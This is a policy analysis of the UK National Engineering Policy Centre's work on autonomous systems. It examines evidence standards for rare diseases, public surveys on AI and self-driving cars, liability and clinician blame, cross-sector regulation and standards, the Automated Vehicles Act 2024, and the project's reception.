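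Representative sampling works badly for rare diseases. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, a representative sample of a million people contains about ten patients. If a tool detects all ten, its developer can claim with 95% confidence only that it finds at least 74% of cases. An unrepresentative sample of 300 patients from specialist clinics would be much more informative, because if the tool detected all of them, the developer could claim at least 99% with the same confidence.

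The National Engineering Policy Centre partly recognised this. Elsewhere in the same study, it asked for data that is "representative and enriched" so that algorithms can learn rare abnormalities, and it suggested synthetic data, which developers would have to validate against real cases. It did not reconcile these proposals with the ban on approval.

Enrichment also fails when there are too few patients. About 700 people in the UK have a disease this rare, and a minority making up 2% of the population would include about 14 of them, too few for any developer to show that the tool works equally well for that group. Refusing approval would protect those 14 from an unproven tool by denying it to everybody, including patients whose doctors have never seen a case. Menon and Alexander ask whether a system's risk is justifiable where there is no existing diagnosis or treatment for it to replace.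 Approving the tool only for groups with good evidence seems better than a ban, though it would leave the minority waiting, which is the inequality that worried the NEPC.

### What surveys found

The healthcare study took its main evidence on public attitudes from a 2018 survey by the RSA (the Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce) and the polling company YouGov. Balaram, Greenham and Leonard report in *Artificial Intelligence* that the survey sampled 2,000 people online and was representative of the UK. Of those surveyed, 74% were unfamiliar with automated decision systems in healthcare, 48% opposed their use there and 20% supported it.

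The question was about systems that "aid" decisions, so the 48% were objecting to something milder than autonomy in the project's sense. In a separate question, 64% were uncomfortable with full automation in general. The NEPC also reported, alongside a proposed machine for delivering drugs, that 61% were concerned about AI's lack of empathy. But that question was not about healthcare, and respondents had to pick their top two worries from a list. When researchers tried out the drug-delivery system, patients were positive and assumed it must be safe if the NHS was using it. People's answers about AI in the abstract may therefore be a poor guide to how they react when an institution they trust offers it.

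These figures are now eight years old. More recent UK surveys have mostly asked about self-driving vehicles:

- In September 2025, Huseyin (2025), in *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows*, reported on more than 1,000 drivers. Of these, 54% would not use a fully self-driving car, and 73% trusted their own judgement more than the car's systems.
- In March 2026, BMG Research surveyed 1,540 people in Great Britain. A clear majority wanted government and regulators to act before robotaxi services scale up, according to Highways News' *Britons ‘cautious but curious’ about driverless taxis*.
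- In April 2026, Opinium's *Public attitudes to driverless cars* (2026) found that a slim majority could name at least one benefit, but the most common single answer was that there are none.
- A YouGov survey of over 1,000 Londoners for the London Assembly, carried out as companies sought approval to carry passengers there, found 42% against autonomous passenger vehicles and 29% in favour.

The surveys' samples and questions differ too much to show a trend, and the 2025 survey covered only drivers, but all of the surveys suggest that people are cautious. A regulator cannot work out from them how safe a car should be, because somebody who refuses to ride in a robotaxi may be worried about jobs or privacy rather than safety. In the London survey, only 17% had much trust in the companies to handle personal data.

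### Acceptance or influence

The Royal Academy of Engineering's press notice on the overview report gives no numbers or method for the NEPC's consultation of the public. The later work relied on experts, although the healthcare interviews included the third sector, possibly patient charities.

Better ways to involve the public already existed. In late 2018, a UK public dialogue on self-driving cars brought together about 30 people in each of five places to hear about the technology and question experts. Stilgoe, in *A public consultation on self-driving cars has raised important and challenging questions*, says the dialogue treated them as citizens, whereas earlier research had mostly treated people as potential consumers. The RSA (2019), in partnership with the AI company DeepMind, ran a citizens' jury on automated decisions that met for three and a half days. The organisers had promised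 the jurors an explanation if nobody acted on their recommendations.

The NEPC made no comparable promise, and much of its language is about winning people over. One of the six challenges is "public acceptance", which the transport study calls one of the biggest obstacles to autonomy. In the press notice for that study, the Royal Academy of Engineering quoted Paul Newman, the self-driving developer in the working group. He admitted that these systems would make mistakes unlike human ones and called for an open public conversation "to build a culture of trust". His candour is welcome, but a conversation meant to build trust has no obvious place for people who listen carefully and remain opposed.

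The National Engineering Policy Centre said that removing human oversight altogether should be an active decision, informed by the public as well as industry and policymakers. In healthcare, it wanted patient groups to help design systems and decide how safe is safe enough. The project said it wanted people to shape decisions, but its later consultations gave ordinary people little chance to do so.

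The government has since tried something closer to this for self-driving vehicles. *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) reports research in which members of the public had time to learn about the legal safety standard of "careful and competent" driving and discuss its trade-offs. The findings will inform the government's statement of safety principles.

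## Regulation, responsibility and the project's reception

A safety standard is little use unless someone enforces it, and someone also has to take responsibility for the harm when a system fails to meet it.

### Liability, blame and professional duty

In its healthcare study, the National Engineering Policy Centre distinguished legal liability from moral responsibility. Legal liability is what the law holds a person or company accountable for. Moral responsibility is how far someone deserves praise or blame for a decision by a system they had some control over. The project's original framework included professional responsibility, which covers engineers' obligations under their profession's standards and codes of practice.

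Legal liability and moral blame can fall on different people. Suppose a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian because of a fault that one of its engineers had noticed but not reported. The company's insurer may have to compensate the pedestrian, although nobody at the insurer did anything wrong. The engineer deserves much of the blame, and a professional body might discipline her even if no court convicts her.

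The law on compensation was already fairly clear for cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The National Engineering Policy Centre said in its transport study that the root cause of a failure is hard to find in complex systems, so it wanted companies to share more information. It also thought the criminal law would be unlikely to hold an individual engineer liable, because the engineer would not be "mentally culpable". That is plausible for an honest mistake, but less so if the engineer hid a fault.

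The project covered professional duty less fully. Engineers already had four ethical principles, which de Leeuw lists as accuracy and rigour, honesty and integrity, respect for life, law and public good, and responsible leadership. These clearly require the engineer in the example to speak up, but they are much less help in deciding how much room a car should give a cyclist.

### The clinician's dilemma

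A clinician who uses a decision-support tool remains responsible for the final decision, so she may be blamed for following bad advice. According to the healthcare study, she may also seem at fault if she overrides the tool and the patient does badly. The NEPC worried that fear of litigation would push clinicians to trust the tool even when their wider knowledge of the patient should count for more.

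An invented case shows how this could happen. A tool recommends a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke patient. The doctor knows the patient's history and thinks there is a 60% chance that the drug will do more harm than good. If both mistakes are equally bad for the patient, she should withhold it. But suppose she expects three times as much blame for a wrong override as for wrongly following the tool:

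- Expected blame if she follows the tool: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.
- Expected blame if she overrides it: 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

The doctor can protect herself by giving the drug. Overriding the tool would be safer for her only if she were more than 75% sure it was wrong. If courts were instead harsher on doctors who trusted software, doctors would have a reason to reject good advice.

The NEPC's remedies were explainable tools, a clear point at which responsibility passes between human and machine, and collaboration to share responsibility fairly. An explanation would help the doctor judge whether the tool is right, but it would not change the three-to-one ratio. A hospital could do more by asking doctors to record their reasons and judging them whether or not the doctors agreed with the tool.

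The study's own definition also ties moral responsibility to control. A doctor with two minutes per patient and no explanation of the result has little control, and much of the blame should therefore move to the hospital or the developer. The NEPC said only that blame becomes difficult to assign.

### Agile regulation across sectors

An example in the transport study shows why the project wanted regulation to be agile. In 2019 an uncrewed vessel operated by SEA-KIT crossed from the UK to Belgium, which required an agreement between the two countries and a lot of legal work. The vessel was exempt from the usual load line certificate, which concerns how deeply a ship may be loaded, but no alternative document existed. The trial prompted work on new documents.

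The NEPC mostly wanted agile regulation so that regulators could amend their rules quickly when problems appear. In healthcare, according to the study, external review of every software update slows down medical apps, but regulators must not sacrifice external auditing for speed.

The project argues that regulators should be connected, partly to reduce confusion. In healthcare, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) covers devices, the Care Quality Commission covers the safety of care, the Health Research Authority covers the use of data, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence gives guidance on cost-effectiveness. The developer of one diagnostic tool may have to deal with all four.

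According to the National Engineering Policy Centre's workshop report, regulators also often have only a few people who understand autonomous systems, and they tend to treat these systems like traditional ones. Many still rely on analysing predictable hazards, an approach that is likely to fail when a system meets situations nobody foresaw. Sharing experts across sectors would help, but only to a degree, because some sectors, such as nuclear, have long experience of fail-safe design while others are starting from scratch. Workshop participants therefore agreed that each sector would need its own standards as well as the general ones.

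### Why developers rarely use voluntary standards

Andrew White told the workshop that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asks the companies it licenses for explicit evidence of safety. For conventional software, this means a safety case showing that the company has reduced the risks so far as is reasonably practicable. The ONR neither requires nor encourages its licensees to adopt a particular standard.

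The advantages of this approach are that a company cannot simply tick off the clauses of a standard and is free to use a better method when one appears. But it also gives companies little reason to adopt a voluntary standard. For example, a company that wants to use an inspection robot in a radioactive store could pay to comply with the transparency standard IEEE 7001, but the ONR would still want the full evidence. Compliance is worth the money only if it produces evidence that the safety case needs anyway.

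Other reasons came up at the workshop. Some sectors adopt only standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which rules out the IEEE documents the NEPC had chosen. Standards for autonomous systems were mostly immature, their language was inconsistent or too complex, and regulators and developers had little time to study them.

The workshop suggested using public procurement. A hospital trust, for example, could write a standard into its contracts. This seems the most promising fix because developers would have a commercial reason to comply and the ONR could keep its approach.

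### The four requests

The workshop report ended with four requests:

- Community: the Better Regulation Executive, a government unit, should work with the UK Regulators Network to encourage collaboration across sectors.
- Training: regulators need courses on the standards for AI and autonomous systems, and the standards need consistent language. The NEPC saw a possible role for the new Institute for Regulators but gave nobody the job.
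- New standards: standards bodies and regulators should develop standards on further subjects, such as security and how people interact with the systems.
- Uptake: regulators, professional engineering institutions, public procurement bodies and Catapults (government-backed technology centres) should promote standards that encourage safe and ethical development.

None of these requests has a deadline or a budget, so it is hard to say whether anyone has fulfilled them. The workshop noted that regulators had no mandate to collaborate across sectors, but the NEPC asked only that collaboration be encouraged. The request on uptake is awkward for the ONR, which had just explained that it does not encourage any particular standard.

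The National Engineering Policy Centre (NEPC) repeated the requests to government later in 2023 in *Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI)*, its response to a white paper on AI regulation. The NEPC added that it understood that a University of York programme had already run a course for maritime, medical and vehicle regulators. Some of the requested training therefore existed before the government could have acted.

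The response also welcomes the white paper's use of IEEE 7001. This is poor evidence of influence because the white paper and the workshop report came out in the same month.

### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the largest change in UK law on autonomous systems since the project began. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the safety principles under the Act, traces the Act to a four-year review by the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland. The Commissions reported in January 2022, so their review must have started before the NEPC's work did. Similarities between the Act and the project's ideas are therefore weak evidence that the project influenced the Act.

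Under the Act, the government can authorise a vehicle if its makers intend it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. A statement of safety principles will guide decisions about what counts as safe. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The government argues that "careful and competent" is a higher standard than "average", since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

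The draft statement has ten principles, including that vehicles should obey traffic law, behave predictably and avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. The government rejected a numerical target because small trials would not produce enough data and crash statistics would arrive too late for the authorisation decision. Assessors will look at driving behaviour instead.

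This is practical, but while an assessor can see within a few hours whether a car brakes smoothly and anticipates hazards, they could easily miss a rare fault, such as failing to recognise one unusual kind of trailer. Monitoring after authorisation will therefore matter a great deal, and the Act requires the government to publish an assessment of the vehicles' performance every year.

The government also left explainability out of the principles, choosing to deal with it elsewhere in the rules. The NEPC had treated transparency as essential for working out who was responsible for a failure.

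The Act goes much further on liability than the project did. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is generally not criminally liable for how it drives. The company that obtained the authorisation must ensure that the car still meets the test, and a licensed operator is responsible for journeys with nobody in charge. The Act also makes it an offence for these companies to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured. The offence would cover a company that concealed a fault, but not one whose engineers made an honest mistake.

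A doctor using decision support has no comparable immunity. The cases differ in that the doctor still makes the decision, but the Act shows that legislators can define when responsibility passes from a person to a company.

Much of the Act is not yet in force:

- 20 May 2024: the Act received Royal Assent.
- 23 April 2026: the government responded to its consultation on permits for driverless passenger services, as Lightwood (2026), in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, told Parliament.
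- 15 May 2026: the part of the Act on these permits came into force, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026).
- 17 June to 9 September 2026: the government consulted on the draft safety principles.
- 2027: the government plans to put the principles before Parliament, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) expects full implementation in the second half of the year.

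Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first self-driving taxi service in September 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets as Europe weighs more* (2026). *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars still had drivers because they run on private hire licences, which legally require one. At that point nobody had used the new permit route.

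The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that the government can grant the permits only with Transport for London's consent, and that in October Transport for London had not yet published its criteria for consent. The committee wanted Transport for London to have the licensing power as well.

The committee also doubted the companies' safety claims. The government cites research by the American robotaxi company Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles. The committee was not convinced that results from American cities would carry over to London's complex roads. It also heard from a former head of transport in San Francisco who questioned the operators' claims. The government concedes that the Waymo results may not apply to other companies or to the UK.

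### Medical AI

Medical regulation has changed more gradually. The healthcare study welcomed an advisory service that the four healthcare bodies were already building. This opened in 2023 as the AI and Digital Regulations Service. In 2024 the MHRA launched the AI Airlock, a "sandbox" in which developers and regulators work out together what evidence an AI device needs. White had described the ONR's use of sandboxes similarly.

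In June 2025, stricter rules on how manufacturers monitor medical devices after sale came into force in Great Britain. The NEPC had called such monitoring key for systems that keep learning. That September, the government set up a national commission to advise the MHRA on a new framework for AI in healthcare. These measures fit the study's concerns, but the advisory service predates the study and many others wanted better monitoring. The sandbox, the advisory service and the monitoring rules also do not settle who is to blame when a doctor follows or overrides a tool.

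### The Manchester workshop

The clearest link between the project and later work is a workshop at the University of Manchester on 2 September 2024, which Michael Fisher of the NEPC's working group helped organise. It brought together six regulatory and assurance bodies, covering workplace safety, nuclear power, rail, shipping, the environment and aviation, and is described in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025).

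The participants discussed inspection robots for railway lines, a radioactive room, underwater pier supports and fires. They agreed that several kinds of evidence are needed, including simulation and physical tests, as well as proof that human operators can step in effectively. They also wanted developers to start the safety case early in the design. The rail group complained that the lack of established standards makes approval harder. Participants at the NEPC's workshop had made a similar complaint more than two years earlier.

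This is very close to the cross-sector community that the NEPC had asked for, but a research partnership between the university and the engineering company Amentum hosted the workshop, not the Better Regulation Executive or the UK Regulators Network. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite the overview report once, in passing, for emerging good practice. The citation and Fisher's involvement show continuity, but they don't show that the NEPC's request led to the workshop.

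### Defence

The project covers defence only briefly. The NEPC published no study on it, and the project's main defence example concerns permission to fly. According to the transport study, the Ministry of Defence reportedly tested Airbus's Zephyr drone in Australia because authorisation was hard to get in the UK. The UK then refused to recognise the Australian results, and the second clearance process doubled the cost and effort.

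The NEPC concluded that countries should recognise each other's tests more readily. This is reasonable for tests of the drone itself, such as whether its controls work. It is less convincing for tests of the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft, because that risk depends on where the drone flies.

The project's other link with defence is an online event in December 2020, where Paul Newman and BAE Systems' Dave Short discussed what the Royal Academy of Engineering called the opportunities for autonomy.

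The Ministry of Defence sets out its own rules in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, and published the first part in November 2024. The rules implement five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Several of these overlap with the NEPC's concerns, as they would with most lists of AI principles.

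### How others responded

The project seems to have drawn few published responses, and several come from organisations linked to it. The fullest outside account is de Leeuw's report on the London meeting, written for ARC Advisory Group, a firm of industry analysts. He urged industrial companies to join the discussion so that its outcome would not surprise them. He also wanted to go beyond testing by designing algorithms with useful mathematical properties built in. He thought systems should explain their decisions too, because plant operators often switch off controllers they do not understand.

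One participant at the meeting complained that only people who can afford to attend the committees write standards, so large companies dominate and start-ups go unheard. He argued that regulation could give some power back to small companies. The National Engineering Policy Centre made the same criticism of standards committees in 2023, in nearly the same words.

The criticism is a problem for the NEPC's own requests, which rely heavily on standards. If large companies write the standards, promoting those standards could strengthen the companies further. Regulation may not solve this either. The healthcare study found that developers with experience of medical device rules have an easier time than newcomers, which suggests that complicated regulation can also favour established companies.

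BINDT and Euro-CASE only publicised the overview report, so their coverage is little evidence of what engineers thought of the project. The computing society BCS went further, producing a paper with the NEPC on managing AI risk in engineering. BCS's *AI Regulation* quotes a complaint about "an obsession with implementing autonomy without understanding it", and calls poor understanding of AI among senior policymakers a significant risk. But this is a joint publication, so it is more a continuation of the NEPC's work than a response to it.

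The small number of responses is hard to interpret, because officials can use a briefing without citing it or ignore one that every professional body has publicised.
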